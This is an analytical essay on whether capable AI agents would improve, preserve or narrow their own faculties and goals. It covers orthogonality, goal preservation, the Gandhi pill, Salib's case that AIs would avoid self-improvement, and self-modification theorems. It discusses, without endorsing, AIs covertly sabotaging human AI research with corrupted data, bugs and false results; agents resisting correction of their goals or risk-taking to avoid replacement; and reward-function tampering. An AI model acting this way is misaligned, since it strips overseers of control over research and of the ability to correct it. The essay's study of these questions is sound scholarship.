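# Whether a Capable Agent Would Keep or Narrow Its Own Faculties, Including Its Understanding of Human Values

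## The two questions and the concepts they rest on

In decision theory and the philosophy of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses its actions according to how well they serve some goal. People are agents, and in this minimal sense so are chess programs. Most agents have limited control over how their own minds work. A person can affect her mind by studying or drinking alcohol, but she cannot delete a chosen memory or double the speed of her reasoning overnight. A program that can edit its own code might be able to do both. Such an edit is a self-modification, an action that changes the agent's own future goals, beliefs, abilities or way of choosing.

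The first question is whether a capable agent that can change its own faculties would choose to extend them, leave them alone or remove some. A faculty is any ability to perceive, learn, remember, reason or model some part of the world. The second question is whether there is anything a sufficiently capable agent has to understand, whatever it wants. The most important candidate is knowledge of what people value, because an agent living among people has to take them into account, and because some philosophers think nobody can fully understand what is right and stay indifferent to it.

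The two questions can have different answers. An agent might be able to discard some piece of knowledge but never have a reason to, or it might have strong reasons to discard the knowledge but be unable to stay capable without it.

### Goals and expected utility

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves a final goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the site If Anyone Builds It, compares agents to drivers who have different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. Using these terms doesn't require a view about whether machines have an inner life. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) allows readers to take words like "fear" and "goal" as metaphors, so long as the system acts as if it had such states.

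A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, so it weighs each number by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a chess program will play 1,000 games next year, and its utility is the number it wins. With its present search routine, its expected number of wins is 600. It could install a new routine that has a 90% chance of working, which would give 800 wins, and a 10% chance of containing a bug, which would give 300. The expected utility of installing it is 0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 300 = 750, which is more than 600, so the program installs it.

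In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation to AI researchers, Omohundro (2009) appeals to a theorem from economics to argue that a capable agent would choose in this way. On this theorem, an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility or lose resources for nothing. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles without ever becoming better off by her own standards. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks this kind of argument proves less than it seems to. An agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it meets nobody able to exploit them or has a policy of never betting, and it saves the effort of removing them. So expected utility is probably best treated as an idealisation that fits an agent better the more it loses from its mistakes.

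### The orthogonality thesis

The chess program's arithmetic doesn't depend on chess, and its method would be the same if the numbers counted grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and leaves aside any richer notion of being reasonable. He illustrates the difference with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is wholly indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

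As caveats, Bostrom notes that a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a brilliant mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay brilliant for long. With the second caveat, he concedes that goals can affect intelligence once a mind can edit itself.

The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are common, and some objections miss this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls stories about a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence is thoroughly value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of organisms, and it bears on what minds with a certain history are likely to want, but it leaves open whether a mind with a different history could want something else. *Will artificial agents pursue power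 by default?* (2025) gives a more cautious wording that is easier to defend: training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare.

### Why most goals seem to favour a better mind and the same goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even if goals can vary this freely, we can predict some of what an unknown agent would do to itself. He described several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present in sufficiently advanced systems unless something counteracts them. Two of these concern an agent's own mind.

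One concept is self-improvement. A one-time effort to make its algorithms more efficient, or to learn faster, improves an agent's performance at its task from then on. The other is goal preservation, the tendency of an agent to keep its final goals unchanged because doing so better serves its present goals. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines somebody trying to add checkers to a chess robot's utility function. The robot resists, because a robot that also cares about checkers will play less chess. It judges the proposed change by its current goals, which give no value to future enjoyment of checkers.

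Bostrom makes the same two arguments under the names "cognitive enhancement" and "goal-content integrity". Better reasoning tends to improve an agent's decisions, whatever its goals. And an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. This doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which any sensible agent revises as it learns. He lists exceptions to both arguments, such as agents that gain by letting others see them change.

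But the arguments are weaker than they first look, and some are weaker than others. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue, which people often confuse. Being a billionaire would help him with most of his ends, but he doesn't try to become one, given what the attempt would require and how likely it is to fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to start a research programme on its own cognition, because that would delay the milk.

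To get beyond examples, Gallow models an agent's desires as a function that assigns a number to each way the world might be. He draws that function at random from all the possible ones, fixes a decision, and asks which option a rational agent would probably take. He finds biases towards options that leave less to chance, towards options that keep more choices open later, and towards preserving one's desires, but none towards cognitive enhancement as such. Still, an agent can sometimes serve its goals best by changing them. For example, an agent might want only to push the left-hand button as often as possible. If pushing it makes the agent want to push the right-hand button, and pushing that one makes it want to push the left-hand one again, the agent does best by letting its goals change.

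How much this weakens Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments depends on whether random desires are a good model of the agents people care about. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument, but notes that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. Many of the tasks people would build a powerful agent for are long and open-ended, and for those the case that the agent would want a better mind looks fairly strong. Bostrom's own clearest case is even narrower. It involves an agent that has more or less unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

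Agents with several goals are a harder case, because something can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation, and it also applies to faculties. For example, a chess program with the goals of winning and playing in a recognisably human style might reject a stronger search routine that would help it win but make its play less human.

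Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned one. This seems right about what rationality forbids after the change, but it has less force against an agent that scores the change beforehand, as it would any other action. When the chess program chooses between "stay as I am" and "become a checkers player", it gives the second option a low score and so does not change.

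### When a better mind might want something else

The two tendencies can conflict when one agent has both. Omohundro noted in his talk that improving an algorithm benefits the agent for the whole of its future, but subtly altering its goals does harm for just as long. He concluded that such agents would study themselves closely before changing anything.

Suppose the chess program's new search routine also has some probability *q* of turning the program into a checkers player that wins no chess games. The expected utility of installing the routine then falls from 750 to (1 − *q*) × 750, while not installing it is still worth 600. The program should therefore install the routine if *q* is below 20% and refuse it if *q* is higher. In refusing, it would be applying the same rule that made it accept the upgrade earlier.

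Salib thinks the risk will often be high enough to matter. Suppose people train a system to make paperclips, and it ends up caring about something that merely accompanied success in training, such as bending metal into the right shape. It then trains a more capable successor against the same formal measure of success. The successor discovers casting, which is faster, and ends up caring about casting. It scores better on the formal measure, but this is a disaster by the first system's goals because no more metal is being bent. The first system can't just copy its real goals into the successor, either. It could find and duplicate the code for the formal measure, but its learned goals are spread across billions of parameters that it may be no better at reading than its makers are.

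Salib argues that whether an agent would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising that the improved version might have different goals, and ensuring that the goals stay the same. He expects the agent to recognise the danger first and solve it last, so for a time a capable agent would prefer to stay as it is. An agent that solved the problem before noticing the danger would not pause. Much of this argument depends on present training methods. An agent that only moved to faster hardware would face a smaller risk, although Salib doubts that even this is perfectly safe.

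In the casting story, the goals change by accident, as a side effect of training. Goals can also change when the agent learns something, understands it correctly, and stops wanting what it wanted before. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this can happen to final goals. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* describes a dispute between followers of David Hume, who hold that knowledge tells you how to satisfy your desires but should not change them, and followers of Immanuel Kant, who hold that some things are worth wanting and that further knowledge should bring rational beings to want them. A reader commenting under the essay objects that Hume's view was not so crude, since if you want a glass of gin and learn that the glass holds gasoline, you lose the desire to drink it. That is fair, but the desire you lose is instrumental, and you still want gin.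 The harder case is knowledge that would change the final goal itself, and knowledge of human values is an obvious place to look for it.

### What "understanding human values" can mean

People use the phrase in at least three senses, and much of the debate depends on which one they mean. Grief is a convenient example.

A salesman who has never lost anyone might know exactly what the recently bereaved will buy, what they want to hear, and when to call. He has predictive understanding, meaning a model of something good enough to forecast and influence it. A widow has understanding by acquaintance: she knows what grief is like because she has been through it, though she might forecast other people's behaviour worse than the salesman does. A neighbour might be moved by the widow's grief, meaning that it gives him a reason he acts on, whether or not he has ever grieved or is good at guessing what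 she needs.

The example suggests that in people these are partly separable. It does not settle whether they are completely separable, or whether having one very fully would bring the others with it. The Oxford University Press essay claims that a superintelligence could reliably benefit creatures like us only if it understood "from the inside" what it is like to have goals that others can thwart, or experiences that can be distressing. If so, dependable help requires acquaintance. But the essay gives little argument for this, and one could reply that very good prediction and a firm wish to help would be enough.

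### Motivational internalism, and where the two questions meet

Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act wrong in itself gives a person at least some motivation not to do it. Externalists think a person could sincerely agree that lying is wrong and still feel no motivation to be honest. Internalists tend to reply that such a person is only reporting what other people call wrong.

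Internalism applies only to an agent's own moral judgements. An agent that knows people abhor cruelty has a belief about people, but holding that belief is not the same as judging cruelty wrong. To conclude that an agent with a predictive understanding of human morality would be moved by it, we must also assume that studying human morality closely enough would lead the agent to make moral judgements of its own. The resulting motive must also be strong, because an agent that is only somewhat moved to avoid an act may still do it.

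Bostrom uses these gaps to defend the orthogonality thesis. If Hume is right that belief alone never motivates, beliefs alone pose no threat to the thesis. If Hume is wrong, an agent might still have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. Or it might be extremely intelligent and never form the motivating beliefs, because it lacks some faculty that a full grasp of moral facts requires. This last reply assumes an answer to the question of necessity, since it takes for granted that a mind could lack that faculty and still be a first-rate planner.

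Suppose an agent foresees that understanding human values, in whichever sense, would change its final goals. If it wants to keep those goals, it has a reason to avoid that understanding and to remove any faculty it already has that the understanding requires. Other considerations may outweigh this reason. An agent that has to trade with people, persuade them or hide from them does worse with every gap in its understanding of them, and it would weigh that loss against the risk to its goals, just as the chess program weighed 600 wins against 750.

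The agent would most like to predict people without letting what it learns change its own goals. If it can, it gets the full benefit at no risk, and understanding human values gives it no reason to narrow its faculties. Otherwise, it has reason to learn about people only up to the point where the learning starts to change its goals, and it has to guess in advance where that point is.

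## Gandhi and the pill that makes him smarter

Suppose somebody offers Gandhi a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He refuses, because if he took it he would probably kill people, which he now thinks would be terrible. Telling him that he would be quite content afterwards doesn't change his mind, because he is trying to keep people alive, not to make his future self content.

The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. In an early version, Yudkowsky himself turns down the pill. He was replying to people who assumed that an AI with access to its own source code would eventually break any constraint its makers had put there. Access to the code lets the AI make the change but doesn't give it a motive to do so. A theorem now shows much the same thing for idealised agents.

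Yudkowsky's pill has only one effect, and Gandhi knows what it is. Few real changes to a mind are like this. Studying philosophy or moving abroad can help a person understand new things, but it can also change what she cares about in ways she couldn't have predicted. The philosopher Nick Land thought the original example was for this reason "more of an obstacle than an aid to thought". Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, quotes this remark in *Book review* (2024), her discussion of his blog posts.

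In his essay "Will-to-Think", Land proposed a different pill. It would vastly increase Gandhi's intelligence but might also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't work out the changes beforehand, because he would need the pill to follow the reasoning that leads to them. Land thinks the choice depends on whether we trust anything more than intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, and he thinks we shouldn't. He calls the desire to take the pill the "will-to-think".

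### What the pill is worth to the present Gandhi

Suppose that refusing is worth 1, which stands for all the good Gandhi expects to do with the mind he has. If he takes the pill and his values survive, he will pursue the same ends with far greater skill, and that is worth 10. If his values don't survive, the outcome is worth some other number, *d*. Gandhi sets all these numbers by his present values, since he has no others when he chooses. If *p* is the probability that his values survive, then

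EU(taking the pill) = 10*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)

and he does better by taking the pill when

*p* > (1 − *d*) / (10 − *d*)

If Gandhi would lose interest in public life without his present values and devote himself to number theory, doing neither good nor harm by his present standards, then *d* is 0 and the threshold is 0.1. He should take the pill even if he is 85% sure that it will end his commitment to nonviolence, because the 15% chance of keeping it and getting 10 is worth 1.5. But if losing his values would make him as good at spreading violence as he would otherwise be at preventing it, *d* is −10 and the threshold rises to 0.55.

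So the reasoning that leads Gandhi to refuse the murder pill can also lead him to risk losing his values. He refuses the murder pill because it would certainly destroy his values and he would gain nothing. Land's pill might leave them intact, so he has to weigh that possibility against the possibility of losing them, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't guarantee that he will refuse.

The hardest number to set is *d*. Suppose a smarter Gandhi would come to believe that insects suffer and would care about them too. The present Gandhi might regard that change as learning. If he values every change the pill could cause at 2 or more, he should take it however small *p* is, since even the worst outcome beats refusing. How he values a change depends on what he wants. If he wants to do whatever is right, and thinks he may be mistaken about what that is, he will welcome many changes that would horrify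 a Gandhi who only wants people not to be killed. I think much of the disagreement between Land and Yudkowsky is about which of these descriptions fits a thinking agent, and we can't settle that with arithmetic.

Gandhi's choice is also less drastic than Land makes it, because he could look for a gentler drug. Suppose *d* is −10 and he thinks there is a 40% chance that his values would survive the full pill. Taking it is then worth −2, so he refuses. A tenth of the dose might be worth 3 if his values survive, and they might have a 95% chance of surviving. Even if losing them would be as bad as before, the small dose is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35, which is better than refusing or taking the whole pill. He could then use his extra intelligence to study the next dose, or to work out what it would mean for his values to survive.

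Small doses have their own danger, though. If each of ten doses has an independent 95% chance of leaving Gandhi's values intact, the chance that they all do is only about 60%. And after the first dose, he may decide whether to take the second with slightly different values from those he had when he set the numbers.

### Does refusing undermine itself?

Land's argument is meant to hold whatever numbers Gandhi chooses. To decide against the pill, Gandhi has to think about it, and in doing so he has already accepted thinking as the way to decide. Someone who won't think has no argument to offer. Land concludes that "only one side is able to think the problem through without subverting itself".

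This treats two kinds of trust as one. Gandhi can trust his own reasoning about what a pill will do without wanting to let a future mind whose purposes he can't foresee control his actions. A stronger chess opponent knows better than you do which move is best, but that is no reason to let her choose your moves. When Gandhi estimates that *p* is below his threshold and refuses the pill, he has thought the problem through without contradicting himself.

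The argument has more force against somebody who wants to protect his values from thought altogether. In *Book review*, Taylor asks how a rabbit would prefer the stars to be rearranged into computers. A rabbit has no preference, because it can't represent the options. Gandhi is in a similar position about some things. "Do not kill" is clear enough when a man is holding a knife, but it is much less clear whether it forbids pausing a simulated mind and never restarting it. Gandhi doesn't yet have values about such cases to protect, and he has to think in order to form them.

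Taylor is inclined to take Land's pill herself. She considers it obvious, at least for people, that examined values are better than unexamined ones. She also thinks the will-to-think is compatible with wanting other things, such as friendship, provided those wants leave room for thinking. This position is milder than Land's and easier to accept. But someone can spend years on the foundations of ethics and finish with the values they started with, perhaps because they conclude that there are no moral facts that could correct those values. That conclusion might be wrong, but the case is still a reason to doubt that better thinking must always lead people away from the values they have.

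### The argument from competition

Land's other argument doesn't depend on Gandhi agreeing with him. Some agents will take the pill and some won't, and Land asks, "Who's going to win?" If the agents that take it keep getting more capable, they may end up in control of everything, and then the values the others kept will make no difference.

This can change what Gandhi ought to do. Suppose that rivals who take the pill would cut the value of refusing from 1 to 0.2. If *d* is 0, the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and Gandhi should accept a 97% chance of losing his values. But if *d* is −10, it falls only from 0.55 to 0.51. So competition is a much stronger reason to gamble if a changed Gandhi would be harmless than if he would be dangerous. If the rivals share Gandhi's aims, though, their success is good by his standards, and he might lose nothing by refusing.

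Land may also be too confident about who would win. Taylor agrees that thinking is an obvious advantage in a conflict, but notes that committed thinkers might be less ready to fight. They may doubt that a sharp line separates them from others, and hesitate to attack anyone who might also be a thinker. She expects that enough further thought would overcome these problems, so on her account the weakness would affect agents who haven't yet thought that far.

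Even if the thinkers do win, that wouldn't show that the losers had mistaken values. A gang that drives the honest traders out of a market has shown only that it is good at driving people out. Land would reply that there is no standard outside the contest for judging values. He holds that the drives Omohundro described, such as self-preservation and self-improvement, are the only real purposes, and that final goals in nature have only ever come from instrumental ones growing out of proportion.

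Parental love could be an example of that, since it presumably became common because it helped parents spread their genes. But a parent doesn't love her child as a means of spreading her genes. Even if Land is right about where final goals come from, his history seems to count against his conclusion, because it suggests that a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that sincerely want something else.

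Competition also may not favour the goal of thinking for its own sake over other goals. An agent that only wants paperclips has good reasons to become more intelligent too. Taylor argues that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would agree about most things for a very long time. Both would turn much of the Earth into computers, collect more of the Sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. They would disagree about what to do with the resources, perhaps millions of years later. If she is right, competition until then would favour agents that expand quickly, largely regardless of whether they want to make paperclips or to think.

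It could still be very bad for Gandhi. He wants the people alive now to go on living, and he can't postpone that for a million years while he turns their planet into computers. Values that require an agent to spend resources early, or to leave some things alone, are at a disadvantage against values that let it wait. This is a better argument for Land's pessimism about human values than his claim that thought is sovereign. But it is only about which values will be common, and it gives Gandhi no reason to think his are wrong.

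### Neither independent nor the same

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles, so you can't infer what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. Land calls his alternative a diagonal because he thinks intelligence and the desire for intelligence rise together. Taylor rejects both pictures and calls her view the obliqueness thesis, after the slanting angles between the two. In her essay of that name, she presents it without relying on Land's ideas.

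Her argument in *Book review* starts from consistency. An agent has a proper utility function only if its preferences contain no cycles like the one that kept Omohundro's traveller driving between three cities. Removing such cycles takes a lot of computation. If outcomes differ in 20 yes-or-no respects, there are about a million possible outcomes and about 550 billion pairs to compare, and real outcomes differ in far more than 20 respects. A limited mind can't check every pair, so its preferences will tend to be less consistent than those of a more powerful one. An agent's preferences therefore depend on its intelligence, so the two aren't orthogonal.

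But consistency doesn't determine which city the traveller should prefer, because she can remove the cycle in her preferences by putting any of the three first. Even a perfectly consistent agent could want almost anything, so Taylor thinks Land's diagonal is wrong as well.

For Gandhi, this means *p* should be the probability that, after taking the pill, he would resolve any conflicts among his preferences in a way he could accept now. It can't be the probability that all his preferences stay exactly as they were, because if some of them conflict, a much better mind will probably notice and give something up.

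The obliqueness thesis conflicts less with the orthogonality thesis than its name suggests. Bostrom had already accepted that very simple minds can't hold complicated goals, and Taylor sees no good reason to deny that something close to an ideal paperclip maximiser is possible. She is much less sure that anyone could build one or that one is likely to appear, so the remaining dispute is mostly about which minds will exist.

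In 2026, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, were still arguing about whether selection pressure counts against the orthogonality thesis. One suggestion was to leave the thesis unchanged and use a separate term, such as "empirical orthogonality", for claims about the minds we should expect to see. A separate term would help because selection can make a goal rare without making it impossible.

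Selection also doesn't have to go on forever. A world government that could prevent any rival from arising could keep whatever goals it had, much as a body with a good enough immune system can survive in a world full of infections. Land's supporters doubt that anything could stay ahead of its competitors indefinitely without stagnating. This is hard to settle in advance because it depends on how quickly competitors could improve and how well a government could watch them.

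### An AI offered the same pill

An AI that could build a better version of itself would face a choice much like Land's. Salib argues that it would usually refuse, because improved AI threatens the original AI just as advanced AI threatens people. In his simplest example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful system to collect the world's steel. The original AI recognises its mistake when the new system begins to take apart the original's hardware. In terms of Gandhi's choice, *d* is well below zero.

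Salib thinks the AI might not avoid this by making exact copies of itself instead, because even a copy could be a rival. Developers train a system by rewarding it for what it does itself, since it would learn very little from a reward that arrived whenever anybody made a paperclip. It is therefore likely to care about the paperclips it makes, while its copy cares about the ones the copy makes. Large groups of copies might also behave in ways that no single member wants, as companies and governments sometimes do.

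Salib also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests with keys. They rewarded it only for opening chests, and in training there were always more chests than keys. They then put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys at least as much as chests.

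He expects this kind of error to be normal. For any goal that developers have in mind, many others lead to the same behaviour during training, and a system will probably earn its first rewards by pursuing one of those. Abstract goals are also hard to plan around. People can easily decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food, but not by thinking about how many descendants they will have. The experiment shows that training can produce a goal nobody intended, but it is weaker evidence about how often this would happen to a capable AI that knew about the problem and tested its successor in many environments before letting it act.

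Salib's argument also treats alignment, here meaning the ability to make an improved version keep the present version's goals, as either solved or unsolved. But an AI, like Gandhi, doesn't need to be certain that its goals will survive an improvement. If a successor with changed goals would be harmless and one with the same goals would be ten times as useful as the original, a success rate just above 10% is enough to justify the change.

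The threshold also depends on what happens to the AI if it refuses. Salib points out that people will probably stop running a model once they have a better one. Suppose the AI expects people to replace it with a system whose goals are no closer to its own than those of a failed successor. Refusing is then also worth *d*, so the threshold is zero and any chance of building a faithful successor is worth taking. AIs that expect to lose the most from being replaced may therefore be the most willing to take that risk.

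### Which ability comes first

There are six orders in which an AI could gain Salib's three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk and aligning its successors.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself, then stops until it can align its successors | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without stopping | High |
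| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align its successors | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can both align and improve them | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

The danger in the table is to people. An AI that can align its successors with its own goals is safe from them, but people are safe from them only if those goals are good for people.

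Salib expects AIs to recognise the risk first, learn to improve themselves second and solve alignment last, because easier problems are usually solved before harder ones. To recognise the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to do machine-learning research beyond the state of the art. Salib considers alignment harder still because there are many ways to build a more capable system and few of them preserve the original's goals. An AI looking for one of those few would probably find several of the others first. He adds that most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment.

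The weakest step in Salib's argument is the claim that an AI needs to understand its own goals before it can improve itself. That may be true of an AI that decides to improve itself for its own purposes. But an AI could make better AI because an engineer asked it to, without considering what this meant for its goals. Salib accepts that people might use systems with no such awareness to improve AI, and he considers this a serious danger, but he doesn't count it as self-improvement. His definition is reasonable for an argument about incentives, but it excludes what may be the easiest route to more capable AI.

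Salib also argues that the most dangerous orders would be less dangerous if they were likely. If AIs tended to solve alignment before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they should be able to solve alignment soon. If AIs tended to solve alignment before they even recognised the risk, alignment would have to happen without deliberate effort. Perhaps any sufficiently capable AI would discover the same moral facts and adopt them, which would be good news if those facts matched human values. He also considers the possibility that each new AI would automatically take on the goals of whoever made it, including a misaligned AI, but he can't think of a mechanism that would reliably cause this.

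Salib's argument is ingenious, but it assumes that alignment is about equally hard for people and for AIs. Salib's reason is that neither can easily read a trained system's goals. Yet an AI might compare a successor's decisions with its own in millions of cases, faster than any human team could. If that were enough, alignment could be easy for AIs but still hard for people, and the AIs would improve themselves without any benefit to people.

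### Holding back together

Competition might push all AIs to improve even if each would rather not. Suppose two AIs each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both improve. If only one improves, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each AI then does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If an AI that improved alone got 4 instead of 2, each would do better by improving whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Salib suggests that AI development might be a stag hunt, which is somewhat easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma.

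He thinks AIs could also cooperate more easily than people. They might show each other their code, so each could check what the other planned to do. An AI facing an exact copy of itself could infer something about the copy's choice from its own. There may also be very few AIs able to improve themselves at first, perhaps only one, whereas dozens of human laboratories would have to agree to a pause.

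The suggestion about code fits awkwardly with the rest of his case. He argues that AIs would fear their successors because nobody can read a trained system's goals. If so, showing another AI your code might not tell it much. Salib acknowledges that this could be a difficult problem. AIs might be able to verify some narrow promise, such as a limit on computing power, without understanding each other's goals, but that would be a more modest kind of cooperation.

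Salib also considers what the AIs would do if people went on building more capable systems anyway. He thinks they could try to prevent it by corrupting data, adding bugs to code, damaging hardware or producing false results that lead researchers into dead ends. They might do so because a new system could be dangerous and could also make them obsolete. Salib presents this as a way AIs might save people from building superintelligence, but it would also mean that people had lost control of their own research.

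The economist Joshua Gans had earlier reached a similar conclusion with formal models in his manuscript *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Salib, Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialise in gaining power, and that it can't solve the alignment problem. These are strong assumptions. The first means that the new system has a different goal from the start, much like the steel collector. Without that assumption, an AI could try to train a successor to share its goals. Without the second, it could wait to improve itself until it had found a safe method.

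Salib doesn't need either assumption. He argues that goals can change even when an AI trains its successor for the same task, and he allows that AIs might eventually solve alignment. Without those assumptions, he has to rely on a ranking of how difficult various problems are, whereas Gans could rely on a model. So his argument covers many more cases than Gans's but gives less certainty about any of them.

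### The forecast of a plateau

In May 2024, Salib predicted that AI progress would level off for a time once AIs reached roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way". By human-level he means doing every cognitive task as well as an average person. While the AIs held back, people would have a fair chance of solving alignment first. He warned that people could waste this chance by pushing AI past human level themselves.

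No such plateau has appeared. AI systems have kept improving since 2024, and they do a growing share of AI research, although people still direct it. Salib observed at the time that OpenAI's GPT-4 readily explained the arguments about AI risk but didn't seem very good at machine-learning research. That gap has narrowed a great deal. If an AI that understood the risk and could help build its successor were bound to resist doing so, we might have expected clearer signs of resistance by now.

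But this is weak evidence about what an AI would choose for itself. Salib's forecast is conditional on AIs having their way, and they don't yet, because people decide which systems to train and when. Whether present systems match an average person at every cognitive task is also debatable, since they are much better at some than at others.

An AI that writes code for its successor may not be making a choice like Gandhi's. If it wants only to finish its current task, it loses nothing if the successor has different goals. An AI could also explain why an improved AI might have different goals without caring whether its own successor does. A refusal to write the code would be hard to interpret too, because the AI might be protecting its goals, following its training to be cautious, or repeating what people have written about how AIs would behave.

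Continued progress is evidence that today's AIs are not already obstructing human research on a large scale, or at least that they are not succeeding. To learn what an AI would choose for itself, we would need one with lasting goals of its own, the ability to improve itself, and real control over whether to do so. We would also need to know what it expected people to do with it if it refused.

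## Agents that can rewrite their own code

Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he judges it by his current values. An artificial agent will refuse a similar change only if its design makes it judge the future by its current values, and some ordinary designs lead an agent to accept the change. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved which designs lead to which choice.

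In one thought experiment, a generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility function is the latest reward, and its designers expect it to use its intelligence to find good moves. But the agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it replace its utility function with "return 1", which gives every situation the highest possible score. After that, it would only have to make sure that nobody changed the function back.

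### Three ways of valuing the future

In the formal model, every action has two parts. The first is what the agent does in the world, such as moving a knight in chess. The second sets either the agent's policy for the next step (the rule by which it picks an action given everything that has happened so far) or the utility function that the next policy will serve. The agent can change itself in any way at any time without penalty. Real agents would have less control, but a guarantee that holds for an agent able to change anything also holds for them.

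Utility at later steps counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, utility one step away counts for 0.9 of its full amount, utility two steps away for 0.81, and so on. If honest play earns the chess agent 0.6 a step, its future is worth

0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + … = 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6

An agent can get at most 1 a step, for a total value of 10. If it rewrites its utility function to return 1 whatever happens, it no longer has a reason to play well. Suppose its play then drops to a level that the old function would score at 0.1 a step. The future after the rewrite is worth 10 by the new function and 1 by the old one. Whether the agent makes the rewrite depends on how it calculates the value of a future in which it has changed.

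| Kind of agent | Utility function that scores a future step | Policy it expects to follow later | Value of honest play | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either (the result is the same) | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will really have | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent wants to satisfy whatever standard it has at each future moment, so it rewrites itself. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep choosing moves as it does now, whatever it does to its code. Rewriting itself and staying the same therefore look equally good to it, and it may do either. The realistic agent foresees that it would play badly after the change, counts this as a loss by its present standard, and leaves that standard unchanged.

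Gandhi is a realistic agent in this sense. Designers could easily build one of the other two by accident. If they assume the agent's actions can change its environment but not the agent itself, they will tend to produce an ignorant agent. If they have it maximise the score it receives at each step, as designers often do in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what it does), they give it a hedonistic agent's incentive to change the score.

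### Why the theorems hold

Theorem 14 shows that a hedonistic agent would install a utility function that always returns 1. No utility function in the model can give more than 1 per step, so with this discount factor no future can be worth more than 10. Installing "return 1" gives the agent exactly 10 from any position. The agent does this even though it foresees that its chess will get worse, because bad chess doesn't lower its utility under the new function.

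Theorem 15 concerns two policies that differ only in one self-modification. An ignorant agent doesn't use the new policy to predict its later moves or the new utility function to score them. Its calculations for the two policies are therefore identical, so it is indifferent between them. It might damage its own circuits because it doesn't realise that this will affect what it does next.

Theorem 16 states that every later version of a realistic agent keeps acting optimally according to the original utility function. Suppose the agent is choosing the best available action, which includes choosing its next policy. If the next policy would do worse than the original after even one possible next observation, installing it would have a lower expected value than making the same chess move and keeping the original policy, so the agent wouldn't be choosing the best action. The next policy must therefore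 be optimal too, and the same argument applies to every policy after it.

Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. That result is weaker, because an agent with several optimal policies might pick one that does modify it. Everitt and colleagues show that whichever optimal policy the agent picks, its modifications will do no harm as measured by its original utility function.

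The guarantee is only as good as the agent's utility function. If the designers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem also doesn't rule out that the agent will keep its utility function but tamper with the chess program that sends the reward.

### What a realistic agent can afford to lose

The theorem guarantees performance as measured by the agent's current goal, and an agent can sometimes maintain that performance with fewer faculties. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. For example, a chess agent that always opens with its queen's pawn has to be ready for any reply, but it could erase everything it knows about king's pawn openings as White without changing its expected score.

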